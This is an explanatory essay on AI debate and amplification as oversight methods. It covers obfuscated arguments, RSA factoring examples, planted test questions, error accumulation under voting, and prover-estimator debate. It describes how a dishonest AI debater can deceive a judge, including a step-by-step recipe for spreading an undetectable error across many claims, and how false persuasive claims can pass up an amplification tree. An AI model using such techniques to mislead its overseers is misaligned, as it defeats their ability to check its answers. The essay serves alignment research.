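In each round, the debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one disputed claim, and a debater who wanted to choose it had to give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up these points, because the debate will soon reach the mistake and winning will make up for them. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses points repeatedly and never finds a mistake, but the same thing happens to an honest debater who knows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

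Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that the honest debater knew was wrong but couldn't find the mistake in. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. They drew the argument trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At every early split, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every claim. A commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball puzzle had doubted each part equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

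The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at producing them. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The trees are good evidence that such arguments can be made about ordinary physics, but little evidence of how often a debater would win with one.

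### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works whether or not the answer is true.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim has enough content to support your answer if the judge accepts it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
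4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated false claims that the judge failed to reject. With enough of those false claims, the debater can easily defend anything.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle, such as "the 10^30th decimal digit of pi is even", and makes two claims:

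- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F. If the digit is odd, the first claim is false. If it is even, the second is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion, F, is false. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob has no idea which.

Alice can split either claim again. To defend A, she picks another statement B, whose truth is unknown, and makes two claims. The first is that B implies A, and the second is that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Splitting both original claims this way gives her four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge would notice that the digits of pi have nothing to do with icebergs, so under the recipe the subclaims must sound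 relevant.

Alice can also spread an error out. Suppose the debaters are counting the primes in a huge range. They know the total, but have only rough estimates for most smaller ranges. Alice claims a total that is 1,000 too high. When Bob makes her split the range, she adds about 500 to her estimate for each half, well within the uncertainty. Bob can't tell which half is worse, so he picks one at random and leaves about half of the error behind each time. After ten rounds, the count for the disputed range is off by only about one. If they need another fifty rounds to reach a range small enough to count, he will almost certainly end up at a correct count.

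### Factoring a number

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Suppose Alice claims that 10403, which is 101 × 103, is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102. So Alice splits the integers from 2 to 101 into ten intervals and makes ten claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 11, none from 12 to 21, and so on up to 92 to 101. Only the last claim is false, because 101 is a factor.

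Bob can prove that 10403 isn't prime without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if it were prime, dividing 2^10402 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The actual remainder is 9296, which Bob can work out with 13 squarings and 4 doublings if he keeps only the remainder at each stage. He now knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false. But he can't tell from the remainder which one, so a guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

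If each interval is cut into ten again, there are a hundred claims, each about a single number, and only "101 does not divide 10403" is false. If Bob guesses at both levels, he has a one in a hundred chance of reaching it. Otherwise the judge does one division, finds that Alice is right about the claim Bob picked, and awards her the debate.

With a number this small, Bob can try all hundred divisions. RSA-2048, the number that Barnes and Christiano use, has 617 digits and is the product of two secret primes. Fermat's test on it takes about two thousand squarings, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. The possible factors run up to about 10^308, so repeatedly cutting the range into ten reaches single numbers after about 308 rounds. Alice needs to write only about 3,000 short claims in total. Bob's chance of guessing correctly in every round is below 1 in 10^300, and if he could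 reliably do better than guess, he could factor RSA-2048.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI systems made several advances in cryptography in 2026. In September an engineer used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work, or about a trillion GPU-years, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers.

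Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's agents made attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper in November, but that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. Later that month, social media posts claimed that an AI had broken RSA altogether. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that these claims were false. Anthropic's new results concern lattice-based encryption, which is different from RSA, and an impractical attack that would need a quantum computer. Factoring RSA-2048 is therefore still infeasible, although a large enough quantum computer could do it.

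### Finding the wrong line in a very long proof

A fast factoring method would break this example, but the problem would remain. *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2017) defines a more general task called Wrong Proof. A circuit describes a proof with 2^n lines. Given a line number, the circuit returns that line and the numbers of any earlier lines it relies on. Two of the lines contradict each other, so at least one line must be wrong, and the task is to find a wrong one. Any given line is easy to check, but with n = 200 there are about 10^60 lines.

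Bob can easily end up with the same task that Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe, although they weren't writing about AI debate. Cross-examination can hold Alice to every line of an argument too long to write out. If Bob knows that the conclusion is false, he knows that some line is wrong, but cross-examination doesn't show him which one.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that Wrong Proof is at least as hard as several large families of search problems, including two to which factoring reduces if the reduction can use randomness. A fast general method for finding the wrong line would therefore also factor RSA-2048. This is strong evidence that no debater with realistic computing power can find the error in every long argument. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and the error in a false argument about caffeine may be much easier to find.

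### What the judge sees

The judge can't reject every argument that has too many steps to check, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew two trees of honest arguments. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The other had more than 20 and had reached a smallest step in only one branch. Both were also fairly conjunctive, meaning that nearly all of the claims had to be true for the conclusion to hold, so a few errors could have undermined either argument.

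Suppose Alice makes an argument that needs all 100 of its steps. If she is honest, every step is true. If she is dishonest, one step is false, and Bob tells the judge that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. A dishonest Bob can tell the judge the same thing when Alice is honest.

Spot-checking hardly helps when there is only one error. A judge who starts out undecided between the two cases would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, and find them all true, to be 95 per cent confident that Alice is honest. (This assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. In the honest trees, the debaters' probabilities for a step were often so close that the judge would have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the right side.)

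An honest Alice has one other defence, which is to convince the judge that Bob would have found a mistake if there were one. His failure to name one then counts in her favour. This works only if Bob could search her argument for mistakes and she can explain that to someone who doesn't know the subject. A physicist may know that a certain kind of argument is easy to check only from having worked through hundreds of similar problems.

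### Which conclusions can the judge still trust?

Because of obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano hold that when the debaters are limited to P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where Bob can go through the whole argument. A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice, but the method is also limited to MA. They add that anyone with enough computing power to go through every step could instead train a model to imitate a human checker and run it on both arguments, without a debate.

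An argument may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, unless it is robust enough to be spot-checked. An argument within that limit could still be far too long for a person to read, but Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is small enough or robust enough.

They think experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer even when they couldn't write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts reason with concepts that make the argument much shorter, and they often trust those concepts because of long experience. The same may be true of a model. Barnes's example is a model that has learned that energy arguments solve physics problems more reliably than arguments about forces. To defend this in a debate, it could state how well energy arguments did on each half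 of its training data, and its opponent could challenge one of the two figures. But a reasonably efficient model won't have kept those records, so neither debater knows which figure is wrong.

For knowledge of this kind, Christiano proposed imitative generalisation, which searches for written guidance that people find plausible and that helps them get the known examples right. Suppose all the huskies in a set of labelled photographs are standing in snow. A neural network might learn that snow means husky. People would find that rule implausible and prefer one about grey fur and pointed ears, even if both fit the photographs equally well. Barnes told Filan that nobody had a version of the method that seemed likely to work. One difficulty is finding a form of guidance that people can understand and that is as easy to optimise as a neural network.

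### Planting questions with known answers

Alice's argument about RSA-2048 relies on a bluff, since she claims to know that each interval contains no factor and she can't know this. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving consider letting Bob call the bluff by planting a test question. He would do it like this:

1. Bob picks two large primes himself and multiplies them.
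2. He asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a particular interval.
3. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can make this question the subject of the debate. He knows the primes, so he can prove her wrong.
4. If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to attack a step in Alice's original argument.

The last rule is fair if the debaters are equally capable. If a copy of Alice can answer such questions, Bob should be able to answer them too, and so find the interval where she lied.

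The method requires Bob to be able to create a question together with a secret, called a trapdoor, that lets him answer it. Alice must also be unable to tell these planted questions from real ones, since otherwise she could admit ignorance on the planted ones and keep bluffing on the rest. Bob can meet both requirements for factoring if he chooses his primes the same way as the people who made the original number.

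Bob can't always plant a question to test Alice. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random, and there is no known practical way to work backwards from the string. Suppose the questions in Alice's argument have the form "given x, is there a w such that x and w hash to a fixed target, such as a string of zeros?" To plant one, Bob needs an x and a w that hash to the target, and finding one such pair is as hard as the problem he is trying to test her on.

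Planting becomes easy if the target is part of the question and can vary. Bob can then pick x and w at random, compute their hash and use the result as the target. Alice sees x and the target but not w, and the target looks random to her. Brown-Cohen and Irving think this freedom to choose the output may be what matters, since planted versions of several other well-known hard problems also depend on it.

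They also tried to get the same freedom by assuming that every question turns up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then pick a random example, check whether it meets the condition, and ask whichever version of the question has his example as an answer. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly decide whether a map has a route between two towns of at most a given length. Nobody knows a fast way to decide whether it has a longer route that never visits the same place twice. An honest Alice who was good at the first kind of question would fail tests of the second kind.

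A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the fresh copy of Alice could just answer "I don't know", since it would notice that it didn't know the factors even without having seen the debate. The reply was that repeated answers of "I don't know" could count as evidence against Alice, but only if the planted questions were about as hard as the ones in her argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't know how to state that assumption usefully. Without it, a rule that penalised "I don't know" would let a dishonest Bob defeat an honest Alice by planting questions harder than anything she had claimed to know. They have since turned to prover-estimator debate, which assigns probabilities to the steps.

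### Are obfuscated arguments rare or easy to recognise?

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob's proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime rests on a primality test, and the proof that the test works is fairly short. If Alice says the short proof contains a mistake she can't find, Bob can reply that she should have found it by now. He can also explain that searching for factors is known to be hard, so his own failure to find one means little. Judges could learn to reject any argument that relies on such a search.

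They are less hopeful about physics. They looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but neither of the two they found works. An obfuscated argument doesn't match the way the debater actually reached the answer, but an honest expert who used intuitive shortcuts also has to construct a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step being correct, but the same can be true of honest ones.

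The debaters could instead argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano call this the obvious next step, but they expect an expert's suspicions to be hard to defend. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. The judge in a debate never knows this either. Even if both debaters can see that an argument is suspicious, this doesn't help unless one of them can explain why. Experts also miss errors, and mathematicians have believed some false proofs for years.

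Obfuscated arguments may be rare because they are hard to build. The probability of error must be spread over so many steps that no step looks much worse than the others. One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that this is easy with factors but may often be hard, and that debaters might be able to know when it is hard. They proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see what the obstacles are. They also thought that a model lying about, say, the translation of a language would soon contradict itself. That seems plausible where many facts constrain one another, as the words of a language do, but the strategy still seemed to work in physics, which is full of such constraints. Barnes and Christiano also suspect that models might be better at this strategy than people.

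The reply to that commenter was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. If someone asks for the best plan, Alice can offer the best one she has found, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can win most such cases if he has more computing power than Alice, so the judge can run the debate twice, giving each side the extra power in turn, and see whether the result changes. This works when extra effort brings gradual improvement. With RSA-2048, Bob still finds no factor even with a thousand times Alice's computing power, so the result stays the same.

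## Does amplification have the same difficulty?

Under amplification, the copies of the model have no side to defend, so none has a reason to build an obfuscated argument. But there is also no opponent who gains by exposing mistakes, so accidental errors may remain.

### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Training repeats these steps, all running in parallel:

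1. H puts a fixed number of subquestions to copies of X, one at a time, and then answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with copies of X.
4. X learns to give, in one go, the answers that H′ and the copies reached together.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers, which lets H use X to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification.

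Each round splits a question only once. For everything further down the tree, X relies on what it learned in earlier rounds. If X learned something false in round three, the answers in round four can depend on that error without anyone seeing the step where it was made.

The 2018 experiments used five small algorithmic tasks. In one, X received a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after a given number of moves. To find an item's position after 13 moves, H asks where it is after six, asks where that item is after six more, and looks up the last move in the table. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

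In these experiments a hand-written algorithm took the role of H, so Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Even with an algorithm as H, accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because H needed several correct answers at once. For one task, finding the shortest path through a network, the algorithm sometimes asked the same question twice and kept the better answer. It could also return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent.

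### People consulting people

In 2016 Christiano described an ideal form of this process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, to whatever depth the question requires. If X imitated H and the helpers perfectly, it would give the same answers as HCH.

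In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and its sequel, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger worked out which problems HCH could solve. Like the first debate theorems, both assume a polynomial-time person and an optimal model. In weak HCH, people and helpers exchange only messages short enough to read. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, and then that it can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

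In the proof, people simulate a computer one step at a time. Suppose the computer runs for 2^100 steps. To work out what it is doing at step i, a person asks helpers what it was doing at step i − 1 and what was in the nearby memory, then applies one rule. The number i has at most 31 digits, so every question is short and every person has little to do.

In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which are references to texts of any length that a person can pass on without reading in full. Strong HCH covers R, the class of all problems that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. Two relatives of amplification cover EXP. In approval-based amplification, the model learns to earn the assisted person's approval instead of imitating their answers. In recursive reward modelling, a separate model learns to predict the person's evaluations, and an agent then trains to score well on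 that model's predictions. These are all lower bounds, so the methods might cover more.

By this measure, even weak HCH does better than debate without cross-examination, which covers PSPACE. But the answer at step 2^100 depends on a chain of 2^100 earlier answers, and one wrong answer can change all the answers after it. The proof assumes that the model gets every answer in the chain right.

### How a false step gets in without an opponent

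After Barnes and Christiano published their 2020 update on debate, a reader asked how obfuscated arguments affect amplification. Barnes replied that the equivalent problem occurs when a question is broken into subquestions that include some the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree built on such a breakdown may reach a wrong answer, and Barnes said people can't always distinguish it from a tree that uses a good breakdown and reaches a right answer without unpacking the entire tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe obfuscated arguments as a weakness of many recursive methods, not only of debate.

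Factoring shows how this could happen without any attempt to deceive. Suppose H has to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime, divides the range of possible factors into 1,000 intervals, and asks a copy of X whether each one contains a factor. X can't search an interval of about 10^305 numbers. If it has learned that the answer to such questions is nearly always "no", it will answer "no" every time. One interval does contain a factor, so 999 of the answers are right and one is wrong. H combines them and concludes that RSA-2048 is prime, and X learns this as the correct answer. If H had instead asked for the steps of a primality test, the same X could have helped H find that RSA-2048 is not prime.

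The opposite can also happen, when X reaches a correct answer that no feasible breakdown supports. For example, X can detect that trial 212's data are fabricated because it learned the signs from two million papers. H splits the question into smaller ones about dropout rates and rounding, and the answers all look fine. H concludes that the data are genuine, and training then pushes X away from its correct answer.

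H could avoid this by having copies of X go through the two million papers every time such a question comes up, but that would be extremely slow. H could also ask X directly whether the data are fabricated, and either ignore or trust the answer. Trusting it would keep X's knowledge, but the conclusion would then depend on a step nobody had checked.

### How small errors add up

Even if X can answer every kind of question in the tree, it will sometimes make mistakes. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, the chance that a t-step result is correct is p^t. The table shows this chance when X makes one error in 1,000 steps, and how it changes when three copies of X answer each step and the majority answer is used.

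| Number of steps | One answer per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

Voting helps so much because the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that more accurate models help in the same way. A model that is right on 99.9 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.99 per cent increases that to 6,931 steps.

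The table depends heavily on the errors being independent. In the RSA-2048 example, all three copies would wrongly answer "no" about the interval that contains the factor, so voting wouldn't correct the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a failure.

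### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

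The team used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new positions. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. It repeated the call for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

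If the right answer has only one serious rival, voting until one of them leads by k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, voting fails about once in a billion steps, so a million steps all succeed with probability 0.999. For a billion steps, a lead of four gives the same probability. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step.

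These steps were unusually easy to check, however. The strategy was in the prompt, so no call had to work out a plan, and every move applied the same simple rules. Each step had exactly one right answer, which meant that the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers also knew all the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before starting. Finally, the errors were close to independent. When the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. (Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.)

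The caffeine review has almost none of these advantages. Nobody has a list of right answers to questions like whether trial 212 has a clear flaw, and copies of one model may well share a blind spot.

Voting can fail even on a puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping, and included the strategy in the prompt. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution has only 168 moves, but on some moves OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Splitting the task into single moves, which had worked for a million moves of Tower of Hanoi, was unreliable here even with voting.

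Extra votes can't fix a step like that and can make it worse. If the model picks the right move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, voting until one move leads by three votes selects the right move only 23 per cent of the time. With a required lead of ten, this falls below 2 per cent.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having each call plan eight moves ahead when the votes disagreed, so that a bad move could lead to a detectable contradiction. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side. They also found that different models tend to have difficulty with different moves, which suggests that a mixed group of models would make fewer shared errors. But planning ahead works because each call covers more of the problem, so it partly reverses the splitting that amplification depends on.

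### Problems that don't split

Some critics doubt that most hard problems can be split into separate parts. One compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but someone who knew both would usually write a better contract than the two together. An engineer made a similar point about designing instruments. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and nobody will see this if one person knows only about the laser and another only about the software.

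The research organisation Ought tried splitting problems by passing a programming puzzle along a chain of people, each of whom had a few minutes to work on it and leave notes for the next. According to one participant, whose account the critic reported second-hand, people spent most of their time catching up and repeated each other's work. Eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. This is weak evidence against splitting in general, because the turns were so short. An AI researcher who had predicted the failure said he would have been much more optimistic with half an hour per person.

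That researcher thinks amplification has several advantages over human organisations. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion. Developers can work out an elaborate division of labour once, and every copy can then follow it. If every copy asks two subquestions, the tree also doubles in size with each round, so 100 rounds approximate a team of 2^100 copies.

The critic accepted the second advantage but not the other two. Organisations tend to work worse as they grow, and their members can cause trouble without being selfish. For example, a copy deep in the tree might come up with a false but striking claim that it thinks the person at the top urgently needs to hear, and each copy above it might find the claim persuasive and pass it on. In a very large tree, the claims that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. This is another way a false step could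 get through without anyone trying to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues respond to worries about splitting by arguing that a breakdown doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do even slightly better than one copy alone, X can learn from the group. They also point out that human organisations often do much better than individuals, despite internal politics.

This is a good defence of amplification as a way to train a model, but checking the steps of a justification requires more. A team can always do as well as its best member by letting that member do the whole job, as happened in Ought's relay. The answer may then be right, but nobody has broken the work into steps small enough for a person to check. If even one part of a long justification can't be split this way, it leaves a gap in the checking.

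Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no suitable breakdown, or have one that would take too much computation to find. They have begun to let language models propose the breakdowns and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Schoolchildren learn a reliable way to split that problem, so it is a much easier test than a contract or a literature review.

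## Does it help to put probabilities on the steps?

Bob lost the debate about RSA-2048 because he had to name the interval that contained a factor. He knew that one of Alice's claims was false and could have said how likely each was to be the false one, but the rules gave him no credit for that. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate, published in June 2025, to give credit for such probabilities.

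*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and whoever wrote it may not know either. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to give sensible odds.

### The rules

Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes like this:

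1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely a "yes" is. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can make them depend on one another, for example by saying that exactly one subclaim is false.
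4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the difference times the round's stake. If it has moved the other way, she pays the difference. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with a higher stake.
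6. In the last round, a person settles the claim, and the judge compares Bob's estimate with the person's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 30 per cent and Alice says this is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims imply 80 per cent, she wins half the round's stake, but if they imply 10 per cent, she loses a fifth of it.

In ordinary debate, Bob has to know where the mistake is, because he chooses which step to examine next. When Bob puts probabilities on the steps, Alice chooses instead, and she gains only if she knows where his estimates are wrong.

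### One hidden error among ten claims

Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming, for each of ten intervals, that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives "prime" a probability of zero. For simplicity, assume that neither debater has any idea which interval contains the factor.

Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of being the false one. This agrees with his zero for "prime", so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. (If he had treated the ten claims as independent, they would all have been true with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. Alice could then have said that his zero was too low and earned about a third of the stake.)

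Alice can now pick an interval and bet that Bob's 90 per cent for "no factor here" is too low. Over many such numbers, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. It is still zero if she takes the opposite bet or raises the stake.

Alice can split the interval into ten again, but Bob then gives each piece a 1 per cent chance of containing the factor, which still agrees with his earlier estimate. By the time they reach a single number, his estimate is almost exactly right. Under the old rules, Bob had less than a 1 in 10^300 chance of winning this debate. Now Alice can't gain anything from her argument, although Bob still doesn't know where the factor is.

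### How an honest Alice wins

An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose caffeine does improve learning and Alice says so, but Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. Alice says this is too low and offers a set of true subclaims. If Bob's estimates for them are all close to the truth, they imply that the main claim is probably true. This contradicts his zero, so Alice wins. To avoid this, he has to misjudge at least one subclaim badly. Alice picks the one he has misjudged most and repeats the process. Either Bob starts telling the truth at some point, or a person does in the last round.

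This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion's probability only slightly. In the June 2025 paper, an argument is stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the claim they support, where ρ is below 1. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, if each estimate is off by at most ten percentage points, the conclusion is off by at most five.

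An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims fails this test, because small errors about the subclaims can produce a large error about the conclusion. Suppose all ten are true, but Bob treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 90 per cent. He will then give the conclusion a probability of about 35 per cent, when it should be 100.

Stability guarantees Alice a profit in the round where Bob returns to the truth. His old estimate is off by more than ten points and his new ones imply a figure off by at most five, so she earns at least 5 per cent of that round's stake. She may have lost earlier rounds, because Bob can follow one bad estimate with worse ones. But the stake grows 80-fold each round in this example, so all the earlier stakes together come to about 1.3 per cent of the current one, and she still makes a profit overall.

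Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Irving explained in the comments on the post that without this condition, someone could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that spreads the evidence over a huge number of subquestions. The argument would then be stable, but nobody could answer the subquestions.

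A model can't always prove what it gets right. For example, it may correctly identify trial 212's data as fabricated but be unable to answer the subquestions that any readable argument for that claim would raise.

### The theorem

The original theorem concerns yes-or-no questions of length n, drawn from some fixed distribution, and sets ρ at 1/2. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can earn at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever Bob does.
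- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size holds her average earnings to at most s/n + η. Here s is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes if Bob is large enough.

For example, with n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a last-round stake of 1, an honest Alice earns at least 0.00099 per debate. An Alice who answers 70 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.0007 plus the margin.

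The 1/n comes from the growing stakes. Each stake is 8/ε times the one before, and there are enough rounds for the last stake to reach n times the starting reward. Though small, a reward gap of order 1/n is larger than the gap that guessing produces. If the full human-checkable argument has n^2 steps and Bob chooses his path through it at random, he finds a single error once in n^2 debates, which is once in a million for n = 1,000.

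A second theorem applies if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. If stable arguments exist for nearly all questions and Alice can answer their subclaims, her answers in this equilibrium are correct with probability above 1 − 4ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a near-best reply.

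They also point out that developers could tell from Alice's average earnings whether training had worked. If she reaches the honest level against a good enough Bob, most of her answers must be right. But if Bob is weak, high earnings aren't evidence of this, since a liar can do well against an opponent who gives bad odds.

All this holds on average over many questions. The verdict in any one debate is only loosely related to who is right, so the theorem is a better reason to use these debates for training than to rely on one debate to settle whether caffeine works. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately.

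### Why a good enough Bob exists

The soundness proof has to show that Bob can set his probabilities well even when he can't solve the subproblems. His estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't gain by betting against them.

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds a Bob to match it. With q subclaims there are 2^q possible patterns of true and false, and Bob starts by giving each the same probability. The next step is a search for a betting rule, computed with a few calls to Alice, that would gain at least a small amount δ per debate on average. If there is one, Bob shifts his probabilities to make that bet less profitable, and the search repeats.

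Suppose Alice often says Bob's estimate for the seventh subclaim is too high, and she is usually right. Bob can run a copy of Alice before he answers and lower the estimate whenever the copy objects that it is too high.

Each correction moves Bob's probabilities closer to the truth, and they start only a limited distance from it. This kind of procedure is called online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that the corrections stop after at most a fixed multiple of 2^q/δ^2 rounds. At that point, no rule of this kind can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers by δ or more, so Alice can't profit by more than about that amount. Theorists call such probabilities indistinguishable from the truth. Bob has to work out each correction for all 2^q patterns, so his size grows with 2^q × 2^q, or 2^(2q).

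A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar models, with access to the same heuristics. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from him. He said this would fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

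The proof doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. Each correction depends on knowing how far the current estimates are from the true answers, which nobody can compute in a reasonable time for hard problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects that any proof of this kind will need an exponential-time procedure, and lists this as an open problem. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob about as good.

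### How large is Bob?

The construction that guarantees stable arguments, which the next part explains, splits each claim into about 8/ε parts if checking the full argument takes about n steps. With ε = 0.1 that is 80 parts. Each part needs about 33 separate pieces of evidence, so Bob has to judge 2,640 subclaims at once, and

2^(2q) = 2^5280 ≈ 10^1589.

The paper doesn't give the constants in these formulas, so this calculation uses 1 for each. Even with no supporting evidence, the 80 parts would give 2^160, or about 10^48.

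At ε = 0.1, the equilibrium theorem guarantees only that more than 60 per cent of answers are correct. Raising that to 96 per cent requires ε = 0.01, which gives each claim about 10,400 subclaims and makes the factor about 10^6261.

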